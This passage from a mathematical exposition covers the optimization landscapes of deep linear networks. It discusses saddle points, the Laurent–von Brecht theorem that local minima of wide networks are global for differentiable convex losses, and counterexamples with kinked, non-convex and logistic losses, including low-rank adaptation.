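The identity block has size r and carries the r components that the network keeps. The block Z_k connects the spare units, and its entries can be anything. The first and last layers have free blocks of the same kind. The free blocks don't affect the output, because the narrowest layer has no spare units and so no path through these blocks can cross it. The global minima therefore form a continuous set, both because of the rescaling symmetry and because the free blocks can take any values.

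### A way down from every saddle

The theorem that there are no spurious local minima describes the loss only near each critical point. At every saddle some small step lowers the loss, but the theorem doesn't establish where further steps lead. In November 2026 Lejay and colleagues constructed paths from any saddle to a global minimum. Their construction requires only that XXᵀ is invertible, with no assumption about Y or the eigenvalues of Σ.

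Their path has two parts. If the saddle keeps fewer than r eigenvectors, the path first fades in the missing ones. Let V be a matrix whose columns are additional eigenvectors of Σ, enough to bring the total to r. The end-to-end matrix (P + t²VVᵀ)A* starts at the saddle for t = 0 and keeps r eigenvectors at t = 1. If s is the sum of the added eigenvalues, the loss falls by

(t² − ½t⁴)s.

(Lejay and colleagues give the amount as ½t²s, which is correct only at the two ends, but the loss decreases either way unless s is zero.) Once r eigenvectors are in place, the path rotates the worse ones into better ones, as described in the previous section.

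For example, let X = I and Y = diag(2, √2, 1), and let both hidden layers have two units. The path starts at a saddle with the end-to-end matrix diag(0, 0, 1), where the loss is 3. Increasing the second diagonal entry from 0 to √2 gives diag(0, √2, 1) and lowers the loss to 2. The matrix now has rank 2, the maximum that the hidden layers allow. Rotating the third eigenvector toward the first by an angle θ lowers the loss by 1½ · sin²θ. At 90 degrees, the matrix is diag(2, √2, 0), which is the global minimum, with loss ½.

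The path runs through end-to-end matrices, and translating it back to the weights needs more care than the paper gives it. A saddle matrix has many factorizations, and the path has to start from the one the network has. When the rank is below r, the set of factorizations is connected, so the weights can first move to a convenient factorization at constant loss and descend from there. This gives a path along which the loss never rises, but it doesn't rule out a local minimum at the start, because a local minimum can also be connected at constant loss to a point where the loss can decrease. The perturbation arguments of Lu and Kawaguchi and of Zhang are still the more reliable way to rule one out, and Zhang's theorem requires a weaker assumption than an invertible XXᵀ. The paths add a description of the landscape between the critical points.

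Part of that picture is a valley floor, which Lejay and colleagues call the critical thalweg, after the geographers' word for the line of lowest points along a valley. It consists of all the matrices PA*, where P is any orthogonal projection of rank at most r, whether or not it projects onto eigenvectors of Σ. All critical points lie on it. To see how gradient descent moves relative to this floor, they reduce the end-to-end matrix to two numbers. One is the relative size of the predictions, ρ = ‖AX‖/‖Y‖. The other is the angle θ between AX and Y, with both matrices read as long vectors. The loss depends on nothing else:

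½‖Y‖²(1 − 2ρ cos θ + ρ²).

For a given angle it is lowest when ρ = cos θ, and the valley floor lies on this curve.

The gradient-descent experiments mentioned in the previous section drew inputs from four distributions, with 50 runs for each, and used noisy copies of the inputs as the desired outputs. At the end, the average ρ and the average cos θ agreed to two decimal places for each distribution. Both were 0.88 for the normal distribution, 0.94 for the Poisson and gamma, and 0.95 for the uniform. The end-to-end matrices were also close to the form PA*, so the runs had reached the valley floor, and the loss kept falling along it.

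All these networks had a single hidden layer. Their saddles are strict, so the experiments do not test the plateaus that make deeper networks hard to train.

### How long the descent can take

Training can still be slow on a landscape without bad minima. When it starts from small weights, the delay that a third weight causes grows quickly with further layers. In a chain of L > 2 single weights whose product should be 1, all starting at 0.1, gradient flow takes a time of roughly (10^(L−2) − 1)/(L − 2) to bring the weights to order 1. That is 333 for five weights and more than 12 million for ten. Shamir proved in 2019 that gradient descent on such chains can take time exponential in the depth, even from standard random starting weights. Achour and colleagues mention that he saw the same in experiments with wider layers.

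The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training reaches a minimum. Wendin and Altafini point out that the general results showing that gradient methods almost surely avoid saddles apply only to strict saddles. For deep linear networks, Bah and colleagues proved that gradient flow from almost every starting point converges either to a global minimum or to a non-strict saddle.

Du and Hu showed in 2019 that gradient descent from a standard random start reaches a global minimum in polynomial time if the hidden layers are wide enough. The required width grows at least in proportion to the depth. Achour and colleagues use their classification to explain this result. In Du and Hu's setting, the product W_L ... W_2 keeps full rank throughout training, so gradient descent never reaches a non-strict saddle.

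Tree tensor networks, close relatives of deep linear networks, can have a good loss landscape and still be slow to train. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies these networks, which replace the chain of matrices with a tree. Each node can combine several inputs and is linear in each of them separately. Such a network can compute parity, that is, whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd. But under the usual model of gradient descent as a series of statistical queries, no gradient descent method can learn all parity functions in a polynomial number of steps.

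Even so, Furman and colleagues prove that the squared error has no spurious local minima among weights that satisfy a minimum-norm condition, which generalizes balanced layers. This holds for every target that the network can represent, including parity. From all other suboptimal weights, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. Saddles can still make training difficult. When the network has learned half of an n-bit parity function, it is at a saddle where descent appears only in derivatives of order n/2 or higher.

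### Networks with nonlinear functions

Kawaguchi also extended his theorem to networks with ReLU functions, but this depends on an assumption that removes the nonlinearity. He writes each output as a sum over all paths through the network. A path contributes its input times the product of its weights if every unit along it is active, and nothing otherwise. He then assumes that every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs and the weights, and averages the output over this randomness before computing the error. The averaged output is a constant multiple of a linear network's output, so the theorem still applies.

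In a real ReLU network, the inputs and weights determine which paths are active. Earlier work on the same question had used seven assumptions. Kawaguchi needed only parts of two, but he acknowledged that the result did not yet apply to practice. His theorem for linear networks does show that if a nonlinear network has bad local minima under squared error, its layers alone did not create them.

In *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinitely many such minima for almost every realistic dataset. The theorem assumes squared error, a single output, at least two hidden units, distinct inputs, and data that no linear function with a constant term fits exactly.

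The construction makes the hidden units' biases large enough that every hidden unit is active on all the training data, so the network is linear on that data. It stays linear there under small changes to the weights. Weights that compute the best linear fit are therefore a local minimum, even though a nonlinear fit could have lower error.

Three data points are enough to show this. Let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1 and the desired outputs 1, 0 and 1. The best linear fit is the constant ⅔, with a loss of ⅓. Suppose both hidden units have input weight 0 and added constant 1, both output weights are 0, and the output unit adds ⅔. After any small change to these numbers, both hidden units are still active on all three inputs, so the network computes a linear function plus a constant, and its loss is at least ⅓. But two ReLU units, one for each side of zero, can compute |x| and reach a loss of 0.

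The theorem also covers functions with slope 1 for negative numbers and 1 + ε for positive ones, where ε is any positive number, however small. For smoother functions, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, Yun and colleagues give a specific dataset on which the network has a bad local minimum even though it could fit the data perfectly.

The construction works at any width of two or more, so adding hidden units does not remove these minima. It relies on a finite dataset and on the added constants, which together keep all units active. Without the constants, and with normally distributed inputs centred on zero, every ReLU unit with nonzero input weights is inactive on half of the inputs, so the inputs cannot all lie in one linear region of the network.

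Even then, bad minima can remain no matter how wide the network is. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues proved this in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (October 2026), with proofs checked in the proof assistant Lean. A fixed "teacher" network generates the desired outputs, and a "student" network trains to reproduce them. The teacher has two inputs and outputs the sum of three ReLU units, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. A student with three or more hidden units could match the teacher exactly, but at every such width the squared error, averaged over normally distributed inputs, has a spurious local minimum.

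They first locate the minimum for a student with three units. They then widen the student by splitting one unit into several copies that point in the same direction and divide its output among them. Splitting a unit can turn a local minimum into a saddle, because the copies can move apart. Here the loss curves upwards when they do, so the point remains a local minimum.

A skip connection, which is a trainable linear map from the inputs straight to the output, can remove these minima. Zimmermann and colleagues add one to both student and teacher. The ReLU function equals ½|z| + ½z, and the skip connection can take over the linear term. The student's hidden units then only have to learn a sum of absolute values, which has a simpler loss landscape. If the teacher's output weights are positive, its weight vectors lie in a plane, and the student has at least as many units as the teacher, then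 every local minimum where the student's output weights are non-negative has zero loss. It is not known whether the planar condition is necessary, or how a skip connection affects networks with more than one hidden layer.

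## Wide hidden layers with any smooth convex loss

The proofs for squared error use special properties of that loss, such as the formula for its minimizer. In a wide network none of these properties are necessary. Laurent and von Brecht proved the following theorem for every differentiable outer loss f, convex or not:

At every local minimum of F in a wide network, the end-to-end matrix A satisfies ∇f(A) = 0.

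If f is also convex, any matrix where its gradient is zero minimizes f, so every local minimum of F is global. "Smooth" in the section title means only that f has a gradient everywhere, since the theorem doesn't require second derivatives.

The proof also needs no assumption on the data, because the data affect F only through f. f remains convex and differentiable even if the training inputs don't span the input space or some examples contradict each other. The last step works whenever every critical point of f is a global minimum, even if f is not convex. For example, f(a) = a²/(1 + a²) is not convex, but its only critical point is its global minimum at 0.

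The width condition is mild for classification. With 784 inputs and 10 classes, a network is wide if every hidden layer has at least 10 units. A network with a single output is always wide.

### The proof

Suppose the weights are a local minimum of F. Transposing the end-to-end matrix reverses the order of the layers and exchanges inputs and outputs, so we can assume there are no more inputs than outputs. Every layer then has at least d_0 units.

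Let R_k = W_k ... W_1 be the product of the first k layers, with R_0 the identity matrix. All the layer gradients are zero at a local minimum, so for every layer k

(W_L ... W_(k+1))ᵀ ∇f(A) R_(k−1)ᵀ = 0.

The proof has to remove the matrices on both sides of ∇f(A).

In the easy case, R_(L−1) has no kernel, meaning it sends no nonzero input to zero. The condition for the last layer is ∇f(A) R_(L−1)ᵀ = 0, so R_(L−1) sends each row of ∇f(A), read as an input vector, to zero. Each row must therefore be zero, which gives ∇f(A) = 0. This case requires only that the point is critical.

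In the other case, the hidden layers send some nonzero input to zero. Let m be the first layer for which R_m has a kernel. An input that is zero after layer m stays zero in all later layers, so R_k has a kernel for every hidden layer k from m onwards. The rank of R_k is then at most d_0 − 1, which is less than the width of layer k. There is therefore a vector u_k of length 1 that is perpendicular to everything R_k can produce:

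u_kᵀ R_k = 0.

We call u_k a silent direction because no input causes any activity along it. The proof needs width at this step because a layer with fewer than d_0 units can send some inputs to zero and still have no silent direction.

The next layer can respond to a silent direction in any way without affecting the output. Let w be any vector of length 1 with one entry for each unit of layer k+1, and let δ be a small number. Then

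(W_(k+1) + δ w u_kᵀ) R_k = W_(k+1) R_k = R_(k+1).

Since R_(k+1) stays the same, u_(k+1) is still silent, and the layer after that can change in the same way. Laurent and von Brecht change all the layers from m+1 to L like this, each with its own δ and w. The new matrices, V_(m+1), ..., V_L, leave the end-to-end matrix A unchanged.

If the changes are small enough, the new weights are also a local minimum, so their layer gradients are zero too. Suppose the loss is at least f(A) whenever every layer is within ε of its original value. If each layer changes by at most ε/2, then any weights within ε/2 of the new ones in every layer are within ε of the original ones. Their loss is therefore at least f(A), which is also the loss at the new weights.

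For layer m, this gives

(V_L ... V_(m+1))ᵀ ∇f(A) R_(m−1)ᵀ = 0.

By the choice of m, R_(m−1) has no kernel, so we can drop it as in the easy case. Transposing the rest gives

∇f(A)ᵀ V_L ... V_(m+1) = 0.

This equation holds for every choice of the small changes, including no change at all. Write it down once with δ = 0 in layer m+1 and once with δ > 0, keeping the other layers fixed. The difference between the two, divided by δ, is

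∇f(A)ᵀ V_L ... V_(m+2) w u_mᵀ = 0.

Because u_m is not zero, the vector ∇f(A)ᵀ V_L ... V_(m+2) w must be zero. Because w can point in any direction, the matrix in front of it must be zero as well:

∇f(A)ᵀ V_L ... V_(m+2) = 0.

The product now has one layer fewer. Repeating the step removes the remaining layers one by one, until only ∇f(A)ᵀ = 0 is left.

The proof relies on the fact that a critical point of F can have a nonzero ∇f(A) only if multiplying it by the surrounding weight matrices gives zero. Nearby factorizations of A multiply the same gradient by different matrices. At a local minimum, all these products must be zero, which is possible only if the gradient itself is zero. The freedom to factor one matrix in many ways makes the minima non-isolated and therefore also rules out bad ones. Trager and colleagues show that, for networks of any kind, a critical point is a saddle if, arbitrarily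 close to it, other weights compute the same function without being critical.

### Two examples

The first example returns to a point from the discussion of strata, W_1 = W_2 = diag(1, 0) with the loss f(A) = ½‖A − I‖². There A = diag(1, 0), the loss is ½, and

∇f(A) = A − I = diag(0, −1).

The point is critical because both layers are zero in exactly the place where ∇f(A) is not.

The first layer sends the input (0, 1) to zero, so m = 1. The silent direction of the hidden layer is also (0, 1), because the second hidden unit is always inactive. Choosing w = (0, 1) changes W_2 to diag(1, δ). The product is still diag(1, 0), but the gradient for W_1 becomes

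diag(1, δ) · diag(0, −1) = diag(0, −δ).

The new point is not critical, so the original point was not a local minimum. Raising the bottom right entry of W_1 to s gives the loss ½(1 − δs)². For example, with δ = s = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.490.

A second example shows why the proof changes all the upper layers together. Take three single weights and four training examples with input 1, of which three have the label "yes" and one has the label "no". The output a = W_3 W_2 W_1 is the logarithm of the predicted odds of "yes". The average cross-entropy is

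f(a) = ¾ log(1 + e^(−a)) + ¼ log(1 + e^a).

The minimum of f is at a = log 3, about 1.10, where the predicted probability of "yes" is ¾ and the loss is about 0.56. With all three weights at zero, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. This is a critical point of F, although the derivative of f at 0 is −¼.

If only W_2 changes to 0.1, all the layer gradients stay zero, because W_1 and W_3 are still zero. If W_2 and W_3 both change to 0.1, the product is still 0, but the gradient for W_1 is now 0.1 · 0.1 · (−¼) = −0.0025. A small increase in W_1 then lowers the loss.

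### Why rescaling is not enough

The rescaling symmetry also produces many factorizations of A, but it cannot expose a nonzero ∇f(A). If rescaling changes W_k to G_k W_k G_(k−1)⁻¹, the gradient for layer k changes to

(G_k⁻¹)ᵀ · (old gradient) · G_(k−1)ᵀ.

A zero gradient therefore stays zero, and a proof that used only rescaling could not tell a saddle from a minimum.

Some of the changes in the proof are rescalings in disguise. In the example with target I, choosing w = (1, 0) instead of (0, 1) gives

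```
W_2 = [ 1  δ ]     W_1 = [ 1  0 ]
      [ 0  0 ]           [ 0  0 ]
```

A rescaling with

```
G = [ 1  -δ ]
    [ 0   1 ]
```

produces the same weights, and both layer gradients are still zero.

With two layers and a silent direction u, a small change from W_2 to W_2 + δwuᵀ is a rescaling if and only if w lies in the column space of W_2, the set of all outputs that W_2 can produce. If w = W_2 z for some z, then G⁻¹ = I + δzuᵀ gives the new W_2 and leaves W_1 unchanged. If w lies outside the column space, the addition changes the column space of W_2, which no rescaling of the hidden layer can do.

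The proof depends on the changes with w outside the column space of W_2, because only these changes can violate the condition W_2ᵀ ∇f(A) = 0, which holds at a critical point. The condition means that the columns of ∇f(A) are perpendicular to the column space of W_2, so adding a vector from inside that space preserves it.

At W_1 = W_2 = diag(1, 0), the weights can move in five independent directions without changing the product to first order. Rescaling accounts for three of them. The other two raise the bottom right entry of W_1 or of W_2. Either move alone leaves the product exactly the same, but making both changes the product's bottom right entry to δs, which lowers the loss.

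These two moves also increase the rank of a layer, which no rescaling can do. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya count rank-increasing directions separately. In a 4-6-5 network, at weights where both layers and their product have rank 1, they find 35 directions that increase a rank and 11 that keep all the ranks, and rescaling accounts for exactly those 11.

If all layers are square and invertible, the factorization set is a single orbit, so this additional freedom does not exist. It is also not needed in the proof, because such weights fall under the easy case.

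### Reaching the neighbouring matrices

In *Learning Deep Models*, Nouiehed and Razaviyayn (2018) call matrix multiplication locally open at a choice of weights if small changes to the weights can produce every attainable matrix close enough to their product A. As explained in the first section, if F has a local minimum at such weights, then f has a local minimum at A among the attainable matrices. This holds even if f has no gradient.

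Multiplication is locally open at W_1 = W_2 = diag(1, 0). For example, raising both bottom right entries to √ε produces diag(1, ε) for a small positive ε. But local openness can fail even in a wide network, for the same reason as in the bottleneck example of the previous section. In a network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, it fails when W_1 = 0 and W_2 is the column (1, 0), because small changes to the weights produce only columns in a thin double cone around the first axis, with its tip at zero.

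Laurent and von Brecht's theorem holds at this point too. If the point is a local minimum of F, then no column in the cone near its tip has a lower loss. A differentiable f therefore has zero slope along every line through the tip that lies in the cone. These lines include two independent directions, so the whole gradient is zero. If f has a kink at the tip, this last step fails, which makes the counterexamples in the next section possible.

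### Telling global minima from saddles

The theorem leads to a simple test for critical points. Yun and colleagues proved it independently of Laurent and von Brecht, in the paper that also constructs bad minima for nonlinear networks. For a wide network and a differentiable convex f, a critical point of F is

- a global minimum if ∇f(A) = 0,
- a saddle if ∇f(A) ≠ 0.

They describe their result as strictly more general than Laurent and von Brecht's because it identifies the remaining critical points as saddles. Their proof constructs weights with higher loss and weights with lower loss arbitrarily close to any critical point where ∇f(A) is not zero. However, Laurent and von Brecht's theorem already implies that these points are saddles. It covers every differentiable function, so it applies to −f as well as f, which means that a critical point where ∇f(A) is not zero is neither a local minimum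 nor a local maximum.

Yun and colleagues also show that, even if f is not convex, a critical point of F is a local minimum, local maximum or saddle exactly when A is the same type of critical point of f, provided some layer j meets a rank condition. The product of the layers after j must have full row rank, and the product of the layers before j must have full column rank. Changing W_j alone can then produce any small change in A.

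The gradient test only requires computing ∇f(A), a matrix with d_L rows and d_0 columns. Most non-convex problems have no such test, and even checking whether a critical point is a local minimum can be intractable. In the example with target I, ∇f(A) = diag(0, −1) is nonzero, so the point is a saddle, and we don't need to compute a Hessian or search for a descent direction.

In practice, training only gets close to critical points, where the gradient with respect to the weights can be misleading. For example, if W_1 = W_2 = diag(1, 0.01) and the target is I, each layer's gradient has size about 0.01, which might look like convergence. But ∇f(A) has size about 1, and the loss is still almost ½.

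An inequality limits how far the two can differ. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2017), in *Global Optimality Conditions for Deep Neural Networks*, derive it for squared error, but the same argument works for any differentiable f. In a wide network with no more outputs than inputs,

‖gradient for W_1‖ ≥ σ · ‖∇f(A)‖,

where σ is the smallest singular value of W_L ... W_2. A small weight gradient therefore means that ∇f(A) is small too, unless σ is close to zero. In the example, σ is 0.01.

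The 2017 paper also gives two tests for squared error that do not use ∇f(A). Both assume that XXᵀ and YXᵀ have full rank and that there are at least as many examples as input dimensions and as output dimensions. For convenience, they also assume that the singular values of the least-squares predictions are distinct.

| Network | Loss | A critical point is a global minimum if and only if |
|---|---|---|
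| Wide | any differentiable convex f | ∇f(A) = 0 |
| Wide | squared error, with the data assumptions | A has rank min(d_0, d_L) |
| Bottleneck, with smallest width r | squared error, with the data assumptions | A has rank r, and the layers after a narrowest layer have a product whose column space is spanned by the top r eigenvectors of Σ |

In each case, all other critical points are saddles.

The rank test for wide networks relies on data assumptions that give the least-squares solution full rank, and it can fail without them. If X = I and Y = diag(1, 0), the weights W_1 = W_2 = diag(1, 0) fit the data perfectly, but their product A has rank 1, so the rank test would classify this global minimum as a saddle. The gradient test classifies it correctly because ∇f(A) = 0. Even without these data assumptions, a critical point whose end-to-end matrix has full rank is a global minimum for every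 differentiable convex f.

The gradient test fails in a bottleneck network. With X = I, Y = diag(2, √2, 1) and one hidden unit, the best end-to-end matrix is diag(2, 0, 0), but the gradient there is ∇f(A) = −diag(0, √2, 1) rather than zero. The column-space test still works, because W_2 points along the first axis at the global minimum, as the test requires, but along the second axis at the saddle diag(0, √2, 0).

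### Regions without saddles

The test also identifies parts of the weight space where every critical point is a global minimum. Hardt and Ma had studied linear residual networks, in which each layer is the identity matrix plus a trainable matrix. They assumed squared error and data from a linear map with positive determinant, plus noise. They showed that every critical point is a global minimum in the region where each trainable matrix has largest singular value below 1.

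Yun and colleagues obtain this as a special case. Under the condition on the singular values, every layer is invertible, so the end-to-end matrix has full rank. They also drop the assumption about the determinant, but this gains less than it might seem, because all layers in the region have positive determinants and so does their product. If the true map has a negative determinant, the region contains no global minimum, and therefore no critical point.

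For networks with a single output, the saddle-free region is larger. Trager and colleagues show that if f is smooth and convex, every critical point with a nonzero end-to-end matrix A is a global minimum. Since A is nonzero, W_L ... W_2 is a nonzero row p, and the gradient for W_1 is pᵀ ∇f(A). This product of a column and a row is zero only if ∇f(A) is zero.

All saddles of such a network therefore have the same loss, f(0), which is log 2 in the example with three weights and cross-entropy. Any critical point with a lower loss is a global minimum.

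### Losses that the theorem covers

A training loss usually adds up one term for each example. Let x_i be an input, z_i = Ax_i the network's output for it, and g_i the gradient of that example's loss with respect to z_i. Then

∇f(A) = g_1 x_1ᵀ + g_2 x_2ᵀ + ... + g_n x_nᵀ.

If each example's loss is convex and differentiable in the output, then f is convex and differentiable in A. Laurent and von Brecht give squared error, logistic loss and cross-entropy as examples. Huber loss and squared hinge loss also satisfy the conditions.

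| Loss | Loss for one example | Gradient with respect to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | ½‖z − y‖² | z − y |
| Logistic, with label y = 1 or −1 | log(1 + e^(−yz)) | −y/(1 + e^(yz)) |
| Cross-entropy, with correct class c | log(e^(z_1) + ... + e^(z_n)) − z_c | predicted probabilities, minus 1 for class c |
| Huber, with threshold 1 | ½(z − y)² for errors up to 1, then \|z − y\| − ½ | z − y, limited to the range from −1 to 1 |
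| Squared hinge, with label y = 1 or −1 | max(0, 1 − yz)² | −2y · max(0, 1 − yz) |

Under squared error, the condition ∇f(A) = 0 becomes (AX − Y)Xᵀ = 0, so each output's errors across the training set are perpendicular to every input coordinate. Under cross-entropy, it means that for each class, the sum of all inputs weighted by their predicted probabilities of being in that class equals the sum of the inputs that belong to it. In the example with four inputs of 1, this gives 4p = 3, so p = ¾. Under logistic loss and cross-entropy, no finite A satisfies the condition for some datasets, and F then has no local minima.

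The theorem does not cover absolute error or the ordinary hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yz), because both have kinks. Zhang notes that a smooth approximation called the modified Huber loss can replace the hinge loss.

The theorem also allows penalties on the end-to-end matrix A. If f is convex and differentiable, then so is f(A) + λ‖A‖² for any positive λ. Weight decay is different because it depends on the individual layers.

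Because f can be any differentiable convex function, the theorem also applies to parts of a larger network. Zhang's reduction of deep networks to two layers begins by applying the theorem to the layers on one side of the narrowest layer. With the weights on the other side fixed, the loss is a convex differentiable function of the product of these layers, which form a wide network.

The same approach works for networks that add the outputs of several linear chains. If one chain is wide, fixing the others leaves a convex differentiable function of that chain's matrix, so every local minimum is global. Zhang proves that this holds even if no single chain is wide, as long as the chains' smallest widths add up to at least the number of inputs and at least the number of outputs. For example, with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, two chains with smallest width 5 are each bottleneck networks, but their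 sum has no spurious local minima under any differentiable convex loss.

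## Wide hidden layers with kinked, non-convex or logistic losses

The theorem for wide networks assumes that the outer loss f is differentiable. If f is also convex, every local minimum is global. Laurent and von Brecht show that both assumptions are necessary, using a network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs. Its weights are a number W_1 = v and a column W_2 = (a, b), and its end-to-end matrix is the column (x, y) = (av, bv). The logistic loss satisfies both assumptions but may have no minimum. The rescaling symmetry holds for all these losses.

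### A loss with a kink

The first loss is

f(x, y) = |x| + max(1 − y, 0) − 1.

It is convex, and its lowest value is −1, which the network attains with v = 1 and W_2 = (0, 1).

At v = 0 and W_2 = (1, 0), the loss is 0. As long as y is below 1, the training objective is

F = |a|·|v| − bv,

which is at least (|a| − |b|)·|v|. Small changes to the weights keep a near 1 and b near 0, so they cannot make F negative. The point is therefore a spurious local minimum, as are all other weights with v = 0 and |b| < |a|.

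From the origin, f decreases only in directions where y is larger than |x|, a 90-degree wedge around the positive y-axis. Small changes to these weights produce only columns in the thin double cone from the previous section, which runs along the x-axis and lies outside the wedge. If f were differentiable with a nonzero gradient at the origin, it would decrease somewhere in the cone.

The kink also invalidates one step of the theorem's proof. At a kink, a convex function has several subgradients, the slopes of planes that touch its graph from below. At the origin they are the pairs (s, −1) with s between −1 and 1. (Laurent and von Brecht give the second entry as 0, but then (0, 0) would be a subgradient and the origin a global minimum.) At a local minimum with v = 0, some subgradient must be perpendicular to W_2. This subgradient is (0, −1) for W_2 = (1, 0) and (δ, −1) for W_2 = (1, δ). Because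 the two differ, the proof can't subtract the conditions at these weight settings, a step that requires the same gradient in both.

Replacing |x| by x² removes the kink at the origin. Near the same weights, the objective becomes

F = a²v² − bv.

With a = 1, b = 0.1 and v = 0.05, the loss is −0.0025. With b = 0 it is v², which is positive for any nonzero v. The point is now a saddle, and it is strict because the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, 1 − √2 ≈ −0.41.

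The new loss still has a kink at y = 1, but that one can't create a bad minimum. Nouiehed and Razaviyayn prove that multiplication is locally open wherever the end-to-end matrix has the highest rank the network allows, so a kink can create a bad minimum only at a matrix of lower rank. In this network, the only such matrix is the zero column.

Commonly used losses can also have kinks at the origin. Absolute error on a single training example with input 1 and desired outputs (0, 1) gives the loss |x| + |y − 1|, where x and y are the network's outputs. This loss has a local minimum with value 1 at v = 0 and W_2 = (1, 0), although the network can reach 0. If the desired outputs are (0.1, 1) instead, the loss has no kink at the origin and the bad minimum disappears.

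### Extra hidden units

A second hidden unit also removes the bad minimum. For wide networks with two layers, Nouiehed and Razaviyayn restate an earlier criterion for when small changes to the weights can produce every matrix near the product W_2W_1. At least one of these must be possible without changing the product:

- changing W_2 alone so that its rank equals the number of outputs,
- changing W_1 alone so that its rank equals the number of inputs.

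A layer that already has the required rank needs no change.

With one hidden unit, neither is possible at v = 0 and W_2 = (1, 0). W_2 has a single column, so its rank cannot be 2, and any change to v changes the product. With two hidden units and W_1 = 0, W_2 is a 2-by-2 matrix that can change without changing the product, so it can reach rank 2.

The criterion always holds if the number of hidden units k is at least d_0 + d_2 − 1, where d_0 is the number of inputs and d_2 the number of outputs. Let t be the dimension of the overlap between the column space of W_1 and the kernel of W_2. W_2 can reach rank d_2 if t is at most k − d_2. Since k − d_2 is at least d_0 − 1, t can exceed it only if t = d_0, and then W_1 already has rank d_0.

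In such a network, every local minimum of F comes from a local minimum of f, even if f is neither smooth nor convex. A convex f therefore produces no spurious local minima, even if it has kinks. However, this guarantee can require many more hidden units than a network needs to count as wide. With 784 inputs and 10 outputs, it requires 793 instead of 10.

### A flat path out

Even with one hidden unit, there is a path from the bad minimum of the kinked loss to a global minimum along which the loss never increases. While v is 0, the output is zero for every W_2, so W_2 can turn from (1, 0) to (0, 1) without changing the loss. Raising v from 0 to 1 then lowers the loss steadily from 0 to −1. Descent becomes possible once W_2 has turned by more than 45 degrees, because b is then larger than a.

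*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (2018) defines a spurious valley as a connected component of the set of weights with loss at most some number c that contains no global minimum. A path from a spurious valley to a global minimum must therefore pass through weights with loss above c. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) points out that a loss can have bad local minima without spurious valleys if the minima are non-strict, meaning that each has other points of equal loss arbitrarily close to it. All local minima of a deep linear network are non-strict.

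No wide network has a spurious valley if f is convex and attains its minimum. Suppose that there are no more inputs than outputs. If A has rank below d_0, its factorization set is connected, so the weights can move at constant loss until the product of all layers except the last has rank d_0. If A has rank d_0, that product already has rank d_0. Changing the last layer can then move A in a straight line to a minimizer of f, and a convex loss never rises along such a line. With more inputs than outputs, the same argument works with the first layer in place of the last.

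Gradient flow does not follow this path in the example. Starting from v = 0.2 and W_2 = (1, 0), it drives v to 0 while W_2 moves only to about (0.98, 0.02), and it stops there with a loss of 0.

### Non-convex losses

Laurent and von Brecht's second counterexample is smooth but not convex:

f(x, y) = x² − y².

This function has a saddle at the origin because it decreases away from the origin along the y-axis. In the same network, the objective is F = (a² − b²)v², which is nonnegative when |b| ≤ |a|. The weights v = 0 and W_2 = (1, 0) are therefore a local minimum with loss 0, although f is unbounded below. Adding y⁴ to f gives it a minimum value of −¼, and the same weights remain a local minimum of the objective.

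Without convexity, ∇f(A) is still zero at every local minimum of F in a wide network. But a zero gradient no longer implies a global minimum of f, and in this example A is not even a local minimum of f.

According to Levin and colleagues, with two layers and a twice-differentiable f, any critical point of F where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue corresponds to a critical point of f. This covers all local minima of F and can include other critical points. The correspondence can fail with three or more layers, for example when all weights are zero.

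A second hidden unit also removes the bad minimum of x² − y², but no number of hidden units can remove a bad minimum that f itself has.

Non-convex outer losses arise in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method for fine-tuning large pretrained models. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W_0 and trains only an added product UVᵀ, where U and V each have r columns. This product is a two-layer linear network with r hidden units. Its outer loss, the loss of the whole model as a function of UVᵀ, is generally not convex because the rest of the model is nonlinear.

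Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, prove that suitable non-convex losses produce bad minima at every rank r ≥ 2, however large. In their example, the adapted matrix is a single number t = u_1v_1 + ... + u_rv_r, and the objective is

α(t² − 1)² + ½λ(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²).

The second term is weight decay. At zero weights, the first term has a zero Hessian and weight decay adds curvature λ in every direction, so the point is a strict local minimum with loss α. Setting u_1 = v_1 = 1 and all other weights to zero gives a loss of λ, which is lower if α > λ. Extra columns do not remove the local minimum, because weight decay penalizes them in the same way.

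The example depends on weight decay, which breaks the rescaling symmetry. Without weight decay, zero weights are a local maximum, and every local minimum has loss 0. With the symmetry intact, the network can have bad minima at every rank only if the loss itself has a bad minimum, like the polynomial in the first section.

Jang, Lee and Ryu showed in 2024 that LoRA has no spurious local minima at sufficiently high rank when the model is linearized around the pretrained weights. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues do not linearize the model. The linearization matters because it makes a loss that is convex in the model's outputs also convex in the adapted matrix.

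### Logistic loss without a minimum

With two single weights and one training example, whose input is 1 and whose label is "yes", the objective under the logistic loss is

F(v, w) = log(1 + e^(−vw)).

Its gradient is −(w, v)/(1 + e^(vw)), which is zero only at the origin. The Hessian there has eigenvalues ½ and −½, so the only critical point is a strict saddle, with loss log 2. The loss tends to 0 as vw grows but never reaches it. Every local minimum is global only because there are no local minima, so the theorem gives no information about where training ends.

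The same happens whenever the data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every example right. Scaling up that classifier's weights leaves its decisions unchanged and brings the loss closer to 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with linear regression, where training selects one of many finite solutions. On separable data, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges.

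With two weights, v + w keeps its sign under gradient flow, as it does with squared error. Here |v + w| also grows without limit, and the loss tends to 0 from every starting point except those with w = −v, which lead to the saddle.

The product vw grows slowly. Starting from v = w = 1, it reaches only about 17.3 after a time of one million, when the loss is about 3·10⁻⁸. A single weight that starts at 1 reaches 13.8 in the same time, with a loss of about 10⁻⁶.

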